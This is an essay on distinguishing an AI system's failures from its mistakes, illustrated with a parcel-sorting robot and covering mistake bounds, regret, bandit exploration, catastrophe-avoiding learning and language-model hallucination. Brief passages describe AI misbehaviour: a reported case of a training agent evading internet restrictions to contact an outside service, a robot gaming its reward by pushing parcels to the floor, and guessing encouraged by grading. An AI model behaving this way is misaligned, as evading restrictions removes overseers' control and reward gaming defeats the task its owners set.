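Case 4 needs an excuse of this kind. The misdirected parcel is a failure by the owner's standard. Whether it is also a mistake depends on what the robot knew, how many later parcels could benefit from what it learned, and how bad a wrong delivery would be. The robot must also be able to learn from the result, which it can't do if it gets a point whichever chute it uses. We therefore assume that it has the chute scanners again and gets a point only for a correct delivery.

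Computer scientists have studied how many errors even a good learner has to make. They have counted errors in at least three ways, which classify the same behaviour differently.

### Eight rules and three wrong guesses

In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) counted a learner's wrong predictions. The learner receives cases one at a time, predicts one of two answers for each, and then finds out whether the prediction was correct. Errors count from the first case, with no separate training period. Littlestone asked how many errors the learner could make at most if an adversary chose the cases and their order.

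Suppose three new customers start sending parcels to the depot. Each customer's parcels all belong in the left chute or all belong in the right one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules for sorting them. The robot has a list of the eight rules but doesn't know which is correct. It can use a method called the halving algorithm:

1. When a parcel arrives, check which chute each rule on the list recommends.
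2. Use the chute that the majority recommends, or either chute if there is a tie.
3. After the scanner shows which chute was right, cross out every rule that recommended the other one.

With eight rules, the robot can make at most three errors using this method. Because it follows the majority, at least half of the rules on its list must have given the wrong chute whenever it uses one. It then crosses out every rule that gave that chute. So the list has at most four rules after one error, two after two and one after three. The robot never crosses out the correct rule, so the last one left is correct and the robot makes no more errors.

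The same proof works for any finite number of rules. If there are *N* rules at the start, at most *N*/2^*k* are left after *k* errors. At least one rule always remains, so 2^*k* is at most *N*, and *k* is at most log₂ *N*. A robot that started with a million rules would make at most 19 errors.

For the three customers, no method that avoids random choices can guarantee fewer than three errors. After the robot chooses a chute for each customer's first parcel, an adversary can declare the other chute correct without contradicting anything the robot has already learned. Littlestone used this argument to prove a general lower limit on errors. Some sets of eight rules are easier, though. If the robot is told that exactly one of eight customers uses the right-hand chute, it can use the left-hand chute for everyone until it gets one wrong. That error identifies the exception, so the robot makes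 at most one error.

A robot may therefore get the first parcel from all three customers wrong without making any error that a better learner would have been sure to avoid. But if it gets a second parcel from the same customer wrong, it has failed to use information it already had. This helps explain why people often treat repetition as the sign of a mistake.

The limit of three errors doesn't restrict when they happen. The robot could sort a thousand parcels for the first customer before it meets the second, and an error on the next parcel would be as hard to avoid as an error on the first day. The proof also assumes that one of the eight rules is correct. If a customer wants light parcels in the left chute and heavy ones in the right, the robot may cross out every rule, and the limit no longer holds.

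### Regret

When no available policy is perfect, we can compare the learner with the best one. Suppose the best available policy would have delivered 900 of 1,000 parcels correctly, and the robot delivered 870 correctly while it was learning. Its regret, the difference between the two, is 30, even though it misdelivered 130 parcels.

Learning theorists usually want total regret to grow more slowly than the number of attempts, so that the average regret per attempt approaches zero. For example, if total regret is the square root of the number of parcels, it is 10 after 100 parcels and 100 after 10,000. The average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the total keeps growing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that a learner can meet this standard while making any number of errors.

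We also can't tell from regret which of the robot's actions were mistakes. A regret of 30 could come from a bad first hour or from a slightly poor grip on every parcel.

### Counting poor policies instead of poor results

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a count that goes step by step. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, restate the definition. At each step *t*, compare two values. One is *V*(learner), the reward that the learner can expect from then on if it continues in its own way, including whatever it will learn. The other is *V*(best), the reward that the best possible policy can expect from the same situation. The step counts against the learner if

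*V*(learner) < *V*(best) − ε,

where ε is a margin chosen in advance. Kakade called the number of such steps the sample complexity of exploration.

Strehl and colleagues note that one can call these steps mistakes, but that the word then refers to the quality of a policy, whereas Littlestone's mistakes are wrong predictions. A step counts as a mistake if the robot is following a poor policy, even if the parcel happens to arrive, but not if the policy is good and the parcel goes astray through bad luck.

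Kakade thought that a learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment can't always perform close to the best. He wrote that an agent that learns as it acts has to cope with its "youthful mistakes". But he also showed that the number of poor steps can have a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. His algorithm treats a situation as unfamiliar until it has tried every action there a set number of times, and it plans as if unfamiliar situations gave the highest possible reward. Because of this optimism, the agent's plan is either nearly as good as the best one or fairly likely to take it somewhere unfamiliar soon. It can't keep reaching unfamiliar situations forever. If there are 10 situations with 4 actions in each, and the agent has to try each action 50 times in each situation, it will be in an unfamiliar situation at most 2,000 times.

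The guarantee holds only with high probability. It limits the number of poor steps but, as Strehl and colleagues point out, not how bad each one is.

### Two chutes and a few parcels

Strehl and colleagues also mention a more demanding standard. If we know how probable each possible environment is, we can ask for the policy with the highest expected reward, taking into account everything the agent might learn along the way. This policy is usually far too hard to calculate, but it can be calculated for "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown chances of success. The depot can serve as a small example, using invented numbers and a calculation original to this reference.

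Suppose the robot can send parcels for a certain address through chute A or chute B. Chute A is old, and half of its parcels arrive. Chute B is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be 75 per cent or 25 per cent. For a single parcel, B's chance of success is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as A's.

If the robot has two parcels to send and uses A for both, it can expect one successful delivery. If it starts with B, it learns something about the chute from the result.

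- If the first parcel arrives, the probability that B is the good kind of chute rises to 0.75. The next parcel through B then has a 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 chance of arriving, so the robot should stay with B.
- If the first parcel goes astray, the probability that B is good falls to 0.25. The next parcel through B has a 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 chance, so the robot should switch to A.

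Each result has a probability of one half, so the expected number of successful deliveries is

0.5 + ½ × 0.625 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.0625.

Starting with B is therefore better than using A twice. If the first parcel doesn't arrive, the failure is not a mistake, because the robot still made the best choice available to it. But if the robot then sends its one remaining parcel through B, it makes a mistake even if the parcel arrives, because it chose a 0.375 chance of success when it could have had 0.5.

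The verdict changes if the robot has more parcels left. Suppose B has failed once and there are seven parcels to go. Using B again costs 0.125 of a delivery on average, the difference between 0.5 and 0.375. But if the parcel arrives, the evidence is balanced again, with one success and one failure, and the robot has six parcels left. Being free to use B for those six, and to give it up when it does badly, is worth about 0.352 deliveries more than using A for all of them. The robot has a 0.375 chance of getting into this position, so the attempt brings an average benefit of 0.375 × 0.352 = 0.132. This is about 0.007 more than it costs. (If B fails a second time, the robot should use A for the rest.)

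With six parcels left, only five would remain after the attempt. The benefit falls to about 0.103, which is less than the loss of 0.125, so the robot should switch to A for good. Two robots with identical experience of chute B can therefore both try it again, and only the one with six parcels left makes a mistake.

The table applies the other ways of counting to the robot with two parcels and compares its expected results in each of the two possible depots.

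| | B is good (75 per cent) | B is bad (25 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries by a robot that already knows which chute is better | 1.5 | 1 |
| Deliveries by a robot that starts with B and switches after a failure | 1.4375 | 0.6875 |
| Regret of the robot that starts with B | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| Regret of a robot that uses A twice | 0.5 | 0 |

The robot that starts with B has an average regret of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for the robot that uses only A. So even the best possible learner has some regret. Counting all regret as evidence of mistakes would be unreasonable, since nobody could have done better with the same information.

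Kakade's count raises the same difficulty. If the margin ε is 0.1, the robot's first step doesn't count as a mistake when B is good, because 0.0625 is within the margin. The step does count when B is bad, regardless of what happens to the parcel. But the robot had the same information in both depots and made the best possible choice each time. Kakade's definition compares it with a policy that already suits the actual chutes, so the count measures how much the robot's ignorance hurts its performance. That is useful for comparing algorithms, but a step can count as a "mistake" in this sense even if the robot had no better choice.

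The first row of the table also shows that some failures have nothing to do with learning. Even if the robot knows that B is good, a quarter of its parcels will go astray. These failures are irreducible error, like the errors the best label reader makes on smeared 7s and 1s.

One objection to judging the robot by its expected reward is that the answer depends on its starting probabilities. If the robot started with an absurdly high probability of success for chute B, using that chute could still have the best expected reward after a dozen failures. We therefore have to ask whether the starting probabilities were reasonable, and this may be a question about the engineers who set them. Many learning systems don't calculate the value of information at all. They explore by choosing at random in a small share of cases. We can't defend each random choice as the one with the best expected reward,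 but we can ask whether the share was sensible for the task.

### Failures that nobody can undo

In the two-chute example, the worst outcome is one misdirected parcel. Suppose instead that one of the unknown chutes leads to a shredder, and the next parcel contains the only copy of somebody's family photographs. The robot would still learn from trying that chute, but the photographs would be lost permanently.

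According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all learning theory assumes that no single error is too harmful. Some models assume that actions have no lasting effect on the environment, while others reset the learner after each round of attempts. These assumptions suit algorithms that learn by trying essentially everything, which would be an unacceptable way for a surgical robot to learn.

Plaut and colleagues therefore change the learner's objective to maximising its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming there has been none so far, and the overall chance is the product of these probabilities. A robot that is 99 per cent safe with each parcel has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 parcels without a catastrophe, although the average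 over the parcels is still 99 per cent. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero, not just the average regret.

A learner can't achieve this by trial and error alone, because any action it hasn't tried could be a disaster. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do in the current situation. The researchers also assume that if an action is safe in one situation, any loss of safety in another is at most proportional to the difference between the two. If a worker has shown a robot where to put a crate of paint, the robot can probably put a slightly larger one there too.

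With these assumptions, they prove that, in general, a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, they show that an algorithm can bring both its regret and its rate of asking toward zero, so the learner can become self-sufficient and still be almost as safe as its mentor.

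This doesn't make it safe in absolute terms, because the pupil will be careless if its mentor is. The assumption about similar situations may also fail in practice. For example, two boxes may look the same to the robot even though only one contains a battery that would catch fire in the shredder.

The excuse for case 4 therefore has a limit. If the robot can put a misdirected parcel back on the table, trying an unfamiliar chute is often a sensible way to learn. If the attempt may destroy the parcel and the robot could have asked a worker first, "it was still learning" is a poor excuse. If the robot had no way to ask, the complaint should go to the people who let it learn with real parcels.

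The developers could have trained the agent in a closed laboratory, where errors do little harm. But Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations once it leaves the laboratory, so it still needs a safe way to learn. Training is also not always as isolated as its designers intend. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped a training run after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside service.

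### Can a beginner make a mistake?

At the start of its training, the sorting robot moves its arm almost at random and knocks a parcel off the table. This is a failure, but it seems odd to call it a mistake, because the robot does not yet have any view about parcels, right or wrong. Perhaps a learner has to become fairly good at something before it can make mistakes about it.

The American philosopher Catherine Elgin defends a similar idea about people in her book *True Enough* (2017). Morales Carbonell, in *Mistakes as revealing and as manifestations of competence*, reconstructs her argument in three steps.

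1. Nobody can make a mistake about a topic without having beliefs about it.
2. Nobody can have a belief about a topic without a network of related commitments that are reasonable and close enough to the truth.
3. Having such a network is an achievement.

It follows that making a mistake requires some understanding of the subject. A person who dates a battle to the wrong year has to know roughly what a battle is and how years work. If they knew neither and only repeated the sounds, it would be hard to say what they were mistaken about.

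On Elgin's view, Turing's machine that types nothing but "0 = 1" isn't making a mistake about numbers, because it can't do any arithmetic. The label reader is a better candidate for making a mistake, since we can understand its misreading of a 7 as a 1 only because it is otherwise so good at telling digits apart.

Morales Carbonell says the first step may be too strict, because we can mistakenly accept something without quite believing it, as when we adopt an assumption for a calculation. He thinks replacing beliefs with weaker attitudes throughout the argument could fix this. That would also make the argument easier to apply to machines, since few people are confident that a label reader has beliefs. He also says that a network of commitments may grow without any effort for which its owner deserves credit, in which case calling it an achievement means little.

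He also asks what "competence" would have to mean if mistakes can manifest it, as Elgin suggests. The philosopher Ernest Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to perform well, but if Elgin is right, competence must be less closely tied to success than that. The two chutes are an example that doesn't depend on beliefs. The robot that tries B first and loses the parcel has performed as well as it could, and its failure came directly from its skill at choosing.

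So competence may be necessary for a mistake, but not sufficient. It also comes in degrees, so no particular parcel marks the point where the robot stops flailing and starts making mistakes. The robot may also become competent with small boxes long before it can handle large ones.

### Error as something to work with

Training software measures error from the first example, long before the system is competent at anything. In *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, Campolo describes how this notion of error arose. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, astronomers and mathematicians looked for a single law of error that would let them find the most probable value from measurements that disagreed. They arrived at the normal distribution, or bell curve, but scientists who studied populations, perception and living things found that not all errors followed it. In the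 twentieth century, machine learning researchers stopped looking for one law and let a program reduce its errors step by step, whatever pattern the errors had.

The program reduces a quantity called the loss, which is often −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "7" and the label reader gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

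Loss is different from a count of mistakes. A reader that gives "7" a probability of 0.6 will answer "7" correctly but still have a loss of 0.51, which the training program will try to reduce. Loss also can't always reach zero. On the smeared labels, of which 60 per cent are 7s and the rest 1s, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.67. The reader reaches it by giving "7" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4, and a more confident reader would have a higher average loss.

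Campolo observes that everything ChatGPT writes is the product of gradually correcting errors in predicting sequences of words. Those errors are part of how the method works, so it would be strange to reproach a half-trained model for them. They are acceptable much like the robot's first try at chute B, except that the training program uses the result to change the model, and the model doesn't have to choose to explore. This excuse applies only during training, so it doesn't cover a false answer that the finished model gives to a user.

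### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes produce confident and plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary statistics predicts many of them. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

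Kalai and colleagues begin with pre-training. They prove that a model trained to imitate text without any errors should still produce some, though errors in real training text also contribute to a model's falsehoods.

A model that always answers "I don't know" never produces a false statement, but it imitates the text poorly. The text contains many statements about birthdays, and a good imitation has to produce them about as often. If the model can't determine which date goes with a name, it has to spread its probability over the 365 possible dates, 364 of which are wrong.

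To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing sentences with judging them. They imagine a test made up of equal numbers of valid sentences from the text and false ones picked at random. The model serves as the judge, and it accepts a sentence if it gives that sentence more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of possible valid sentences divided by the number of possible false ones, which is small for questions such as birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies in the text. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. If both terms are close to zero and the model misjudges 10 per cent of the test sentences, at least about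 20 per cent of what it writes will be false.

Kalai and colleagues give a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. Suppose 200 of the last 1,000 parcels at a depot came from customers who sent only one. The chance that the next parcel comes from a new customer is then roughly 20 per cent. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts it leaves out.

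Other errors come from a poor choice of model. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model has no way to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because its only input is "out of". If "She" and "He" are equally common at the start, it will be wrong at least half the time, however long it trains. A model that takes the whole sentence as input doesn't have this problem. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave the wrong number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells a word out before it answers, counted them reliably. Whether an error is unavoidable therefore depends on what we hold fixed. The two-word model's error was unavoidable only given the choice of model, which its designers could have made differently.

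*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to this work, draws the same distinction between facts and patterns. One-off facts lead to unavoidable errors in pre-training, whereas recurring patterns such as grammar do not.

### Tests that reward a guess

Later stages of training are supposed to remove these errors, and a finished model could decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because the tests their developers care about reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 30 per cent sure of a date would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading,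 and the tenth gave some credit for expressing uncertainty.

They propose that each question should include the confidence a model needs before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 30 per cent sure can expect 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points from guessing, so it should say "I don't know". Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

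Under this scheme, a model that is 60 per cent sure should answer if the threshold is 50 per cent and decline if it is 90 per cent. Whether its guess is a mistake depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, just as whether the robot's second try at chute B was a mistake depended on how many parcels were left. Kalai and colleagues concede that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, but think it matters more that the instructions state them, because a model that is sometimes wrong can't do best under every possible penalty without being told which one applies.

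Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the statistical account alongside two others. The first attributes some falsehoods to training on human feedback, which can reward sycophancy. In the second, Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the true answer, and prove that no language model can avoid all such differences. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but says a model doesn't have to make something up when it can't.

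This looks like a disagreement about whether "I don't know" counts as an error. It does if the task is to give the true answer every time, which makes error inevitable. But a user who writes "if you know" has made "I don't know" an acceptable answer, so the three false birthdays were avoidable failures by the standard of the request.

The wrong dates were also predictable, since Kalai's birthday is probably the sort of rare fact that pre-training handles badly. But they are much harder to excuse than the robot's failure at chute B, which showed which chute the robot should use next. A model with frozen weights learns nothing lasting from a wrong date, and the user who believed the date may not find out that it was wrong. If the model's training rewarded it for guessing, the people who chose the grading are partly at fault. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes evidence that larger models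 can estimate fairly well whether their answers are correct. A model that can do this already has the information it needs to decline, and more practice at guessing would not improve its answer about a birthday it has never seen.

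## Is repeated failure in the same context the right test?

A robot that sends one parcel down the wrong chute, then another from the same customer, has failed to learn something it could have learned from the first. Some people think this turns a failure into a mistake. They propose the recurrence test, which says that a failure is a mistake if and only if the system has already failed in the same way in the same context.

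Case 5 shows how the test works. On Monday the robot misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 for the first time, which counts only as a failure. On Tuesday the customer's printer leaves the same smudge and the robot misreads the label in the same way, which counts as a mistake.

The best argument for the test is that a first failure provides information. Before Monday, the robot may have had no reason to expect trouble with such labels, but Monday's failure gave it one. If the robot does the same thing on Tuesday, it apparently hasn't used that information, which seems to be a shortcoming of the robot rather than bad luck. The test is also convenient, because someone with a log of the robot's failures could apply it without asking what the robot believes or what its training rewarded.

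### Who treats repetition as special?

The American marketing writer Seth Godin gave a popular version of this test in a 2011 blog post, *The difference between a failure and a mistake*. For Godin, a failure is a project that doesn't work but teaches you something, while a mistake can be "a failure repeated" when you should have known better. Cicero used a similar idea in 43 BC, when he urged the Roman Senate to reconsider an embassy it had already appointed (*Philippics* 12.5.1). He argued that anyone can make a mistake, but "no one but a downright fool will persist in error", and by then friends had warned the senators. But for Cicero, the first decision could already be a mistake, and persisting in it was worse.

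Psychologists use a more precise version in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A participant has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Errors that follow the old rule are called perseverative, but *The Negative Impact of Noise on Adolescents’ Executive Function* excludes the first error after a change, because that error is how the participant learns that the rule has changed. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Middle Childhood* uses the same scoring for children, and counts each further use of the old rule separately, even if the child gives correct answers in between. Both studies still treat the first wrong card as an error, but distinguish it from errors that show a failure to use feedback.

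Criminal courts also treat repetition as important, and legal scholars have justified this in different ways. In *Character and Repeat-Offender Sentencing*, Brand (2022) reconstructs an argument that a criminal record is evidence of a bad character trait, which a first offence doesn't reveal. Brand considers the argument valid but isn't optimistic about finding evidence that such traits correlate with criminal records in the way it requires. In *Recidivism as Omission*, Lee (2008) argues that a conviction obliges offenders to rearrange their lives to avoid further crime, and that repeat offenders deserve extra punishment for neglecting that obligation.

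The comparison is useful whether or not robots deserve punishment. Brand argues that repeating a crime reveals something about the offender, while Lee argues that the offender has done something else wrong between the two crimes. Neither argument implies that the first offence wasn't an offence. The two arguments therefore support treating a repeated failure as worse, but not the claim that only a repeated failure can be a mistake.

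### A mistake can happen once

Godin's own definition does not require repetition, because its second half also counts a single misguided attempt made out of carelessness, selfishness or hubris.

Irreversible acts show why he needed that second half. Suppose a worker has told the robot which chute leads to the shredder, and the robot still puts the family photographs down it. The robot can't destroy the same photographs twice, and if the depot then scraps it, it will never repeat any failure. That hardly makes the first failure less of a mistake, because whether an action was a mistake shouldn't depend on whether another parcel arrives later.

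A defender of the test could reply that the worker's warning served the same purpose as a first failure, since it gave the robot the information it needed. This seems right, but it means abandoning repeated failure as the test, because what matters then is whether the robot had the information, which it can get without failing first.

The card-sorting task offers a similar example. A participant sorts a card by shape, hears that this was right, and then sorts the next card by number. *Toward a Computational Neuropsychology of Cognitive Flexibility* calls this a set-loss error. The participant goes against feedback they have just received, but doesn't repeat a failure, because the previous sort was correct.

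A single false conclusion can also be a mistake in Turing's sense. The robot's answer "1" is already false on Monday, so someone who uses "mistake" for false answers can call it a mistake without waiting for the robot to repeat it on Tuesday.

### Repetition without a mistake

The robot can also fail repeatedly without making a mistake. Its original design had no scanners in the chutes, so it could misread the same smudge 300 days in a row without receiving any sign that something was wrong. Customers waiting for their parcels would notice the failures, but that information would not reach the robot.

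A system may also receive the information and lose it. Suppose a user corrects a chatbot on Monday, starts a new conversation on Tuesday and gets the same wrong answer. If the program keeps nothing between conversations, the correction is no longer in the system on Tuesday. We wouldn't accuse a person with severe amnesia of ignoring what we said yesterday. Whether a system retains a correction also matters to engineers. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) separates agents that succeed on a retry by luck from those that retain a lesson.

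Bad luck can also produce repeated failures. A chute that delivers 75 per cent of its parcels will lose two in a row one time in 16. As the two-chute calculation showed, a robot with enough parcels left may even be right to retry a chute that has failed.

The "failure" may also serve another goal, as when the robot pushes parcels onto the floor for points (case 3). A log of a thousand such parcels would look like the same mistake repeated a thousand times, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we can't tell from the log alone which goal the robot was pursuing.

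Even a clear failure to use feedback can have different causes. *Toward a Computational Neuropsychology of Cognitive Flexibility* points out that separable impairments can each make perseveration errors more likely. Two patients might therefore keep using the old rule equally often because of different impairments.

### When is a context the same?

The recurrence test requires the context to be the same, so its result depends on how precisely we describe the context. On Tuesday the light in the depot is slightly different, the label sits at another angle, and the printer has a little less ink. If we include details like these, the context has never occurred before, and the robot can't repeat a failure. If we describe the context only as "a parcel with a label", every failure after the robot's first one is a mistake.

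Goodman (1972) gave a general form of this problem in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Any two things have some property in common, so if similarity requires only one shared property, everything is similar to everything else. If it requires sharing every property, no two things are similar, because no two things have all their properties in common.

Counting shared properties doesn't help either, if having a property just means belonging to some class of things. In a world of only five parcels, a class that contains two particular parcels can include or leave out each of the other three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such classes. The number is the same for any two parcels, so two parcels with the same smudge share exactly as many properties as a smudged parcel and a clean one. In a world of *n* things, every pair shares 2^(*n* − 2) properties.

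We could count only the important properties, but which ones are important depends on who is making the comparison. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* gives the example of airport baggage. A spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. The same is true of actions. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told "Do that again" could reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same movements.

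Engineers who count repeated failures have to choose explicitly how similar two failures must be to count as related. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined 142 failures by an AI agent and treated two as related if the similarity score for their written descriptions exceeded 0.8. By that criterion, 115 of the failures had a related failure later. A stricter threshold could only have lowered that number, so a statement that an agent repeats 81 per cent of its failures is incomplete without the threshold.

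The notion of "the same context" may still be workable. Quine (1969) observed in *Natural Kinds* that every reasonable expectation depends on a resemblance between circumstances, so any system that learns from a failure must already treat some contexts as alike. This suggests a better criterion for the test, which is to count two contexts as the same if the first failure revealed a reason to act differently in the second.

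In the example of the three new customers, the robot knows that each customer uses only one chute, so a customer's second parcel is the same context as the first, even if it is twice as big. But if a customer might want light parcels on the left and heavy ones on the right, the robot learns little about where to send a heavy parcel from misdelivering a light one, so getting both wrong wouldn't be a repeated failure in the same context.

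The criterion therefore depends on which rules the learner considers possible, and we can't leave that entirely to the learner. Suppose a robot considers every assignment of chutes to parcels equally likely. After it learns that one parcel belonged on the left, half of the remaining assignments still put the next parcel on the left and half on the right, so learning about one parcel never gives it a reason to treat another differently. By its own standard no context recurs, and it could misdirect the same customer's parcels every day without making a mistake. To say that this robot repeats itself, we have to supply a more sensible view of which parcels are alike.

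### Repetition can depend on a setting

Even if we agree on what counts as the same context, the number of repeated failures can depend on how a system chooses between possible answers. A label reader or a language model typically computes a probability for each possible answer. Its operators can make it always give the most probable one or pick one at random according to the probabilities.

In the first setting, a model whose weights and input don't change will repeat every failure. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that deleting an agent's failed attempt before a retry led to more repetition, because "a deterministic policy in an identical context emits an identical action". In the second setting, the same model will sometimes give a different answer.

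Suppose the same 100 labels arrive every day. On 95 of them, the label reader gives the correct digit a probability of 90 per cent. The other five are smudged, and on those it gives the correct digit 40 per cent and one wrong digit 60 per cent.

| | Always gives the most probable digit | Draws a digit at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels misread per day | 5 | 12.5 |
| Average number misread on both Monday and Tuesday | 5 | 2.75 |

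In the first setting, the reader gets all the clear labels right and all the smudged ones wrong. In the second, it misreads 10 per cent of the clear labels and 60 per cent of the smudged ones, an average of 9.5 + 3 = 12.5 errors a day. The chance of misreading the same label on both days is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for each clear label and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for each smudged one, so the expected number of labels misread on both days is 0.95 + 1.8 = 2.75.

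By the recurrence test, the reader makes five mistakes on Tuesday in the first setting and fewer than three in the second. But its weights are the same in both settings, so it has the same information about digits, and it misdirects more than twice as many parcels in the second. Even if we count the setting as part of the agent, it would be odd to conclude that the owner can stop the robot from making mistakes by making it less reliable.

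Random answers also make it unclear whether a system has failed *in the same way*. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The model repeated its failure if the failure was making up a date, but not if it was giving a particular false date.

### What five failures in a row tell us

Repetition can be good evidence even if it is a bad definition. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of *k* failures in a row is

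(1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, this is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If we thought the robot could read half of all labels with a certain smudge, five misreadings in a row should make us doubt that estimate.

The chance that the failures were bad luck also depends on what we thought beforehand, so it need not be 3 per cent. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot reads half of these labels correctly and a 10 per cent chance that it can never read them. We can use Bayes' rule to update the second probability after each failure.

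| Failures in a row | Probability of this if the robot reads half the labels | Updated probability that it can never read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 3% | 78% |

Evidence accumulates gradually, starting with the first failure, but the recurrence test draws a sharp line between the first failure and the second.

How quickly repeated failures add up to evidence depends on how well we expect the system to do. If a task is so hard that even a good robot succeeds only one time in ten, five failures in a row have a probability of 59 per cent and are very weak evidence. If the robot normally reads 999 labels in 1,000 correctly, two independent failures in a row have a probability of one in a million.

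The calculation can mislead an owner who searches through a long log. Suppose 320 customers each send five parcels through a chute that works half the time. We should expect about ten of them to lose all five parcels by chance alone, and each of the ten will feel certain that the robot is faulty.

The assumption of independence often fails too. If a frozen reader always gives its most probable answer and misreads an image once, it will misread an identical image every time, so five misreadings are no better evidence than one. Retries by a language-model agent aren't independent either, because its input usually includes a record of its earlier attempts. Gumaan found that this record made small models more likely to repeat the action that had just failed.

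Where the calculation does apply, it supports the conclusion that the failures have a common cause, but it doesn't identify that cause. A robot that can't read the smudge will produce a long run of failures, and so will one that can read it but earns more reward by pushing the parcel onto the floor.

### Errors that show what a learner knows

Language teachers traditionally use the words almost the other way round. In 1967 the linguist Pit Corder proposed calling a learner's systematic failures "errors" and unsystematic slips "mistakes". *Errors and second language acquisition* summarises the distinction for tutors, attributing errors to gaps in knowledge and describing mistakes as occasional lapses by learners who know the correct form.

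Suppose one student of English always writes "she goed". Another normally writes "she went" but writes "goed" once, at the end of a long exam. By the recurrence test, only the first student makes mistakes, but in Corder's terms those are errors and only the second student makes a mistake.

This is partly a difference in vocabulary, since both sides would agree that the first student needs a lesson on irregular verbs. But Godin thinks the repeated failure is the one to be ashamed of, whereas Corder thinks it reveals the rule the learner is currently using, here "add -ed to form the past tense", which may be a sensible step towards the correct one. *Errors and second language acquisition* adds that many regular errors resemble neither the learner's first language nor the language they are learning. The students seem to have made up the rules behind these errors themselves.

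By Corder's distinction, the robot in case 5 makes an error rather than a mistake, because its daily misreading shows that it has learned to treat this shape as a 1. If sunlight briefly reflected off a clear label and made the robot misread it once, that would be closer to a mistake, because the robot can normally read such labels. This fits Elgin's idea that making a mistake requires some competence. It also means that a robot with worse knowledge makes fewer mistakes, because more of its failures count as errors.

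Both the recurrence test and Corder's distinction work only if we can tell systematic failures from random ones. Wittgenstein questions how sharp that boundary is in section 143 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he imagines a pupil learning to copy the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. If the pupil writes them in a completely random order, communication stops there. If he only sometimes gets the order wrong, we say that he makes mistakes, but Wittgenstein thinks the two cases differ in frequency. If he swaps each pair and writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are almost tempted to say that he has misunderstood. But Wittgenstein warns that there is "no sharp distinction" between a random mistake and a systematic one.

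Suppose the robot misreads a few 7s each week, apparently at random. Then someone plots the failures by time of day and finds that they all happened around four o'clock, when the sun reaches the table. The failures haven't changed, but we would now call them systematic. There may also be cases in between, such as a student who writes "went" seven times out of ten and "goed" the other three. She might have both rules and choose between them at random.

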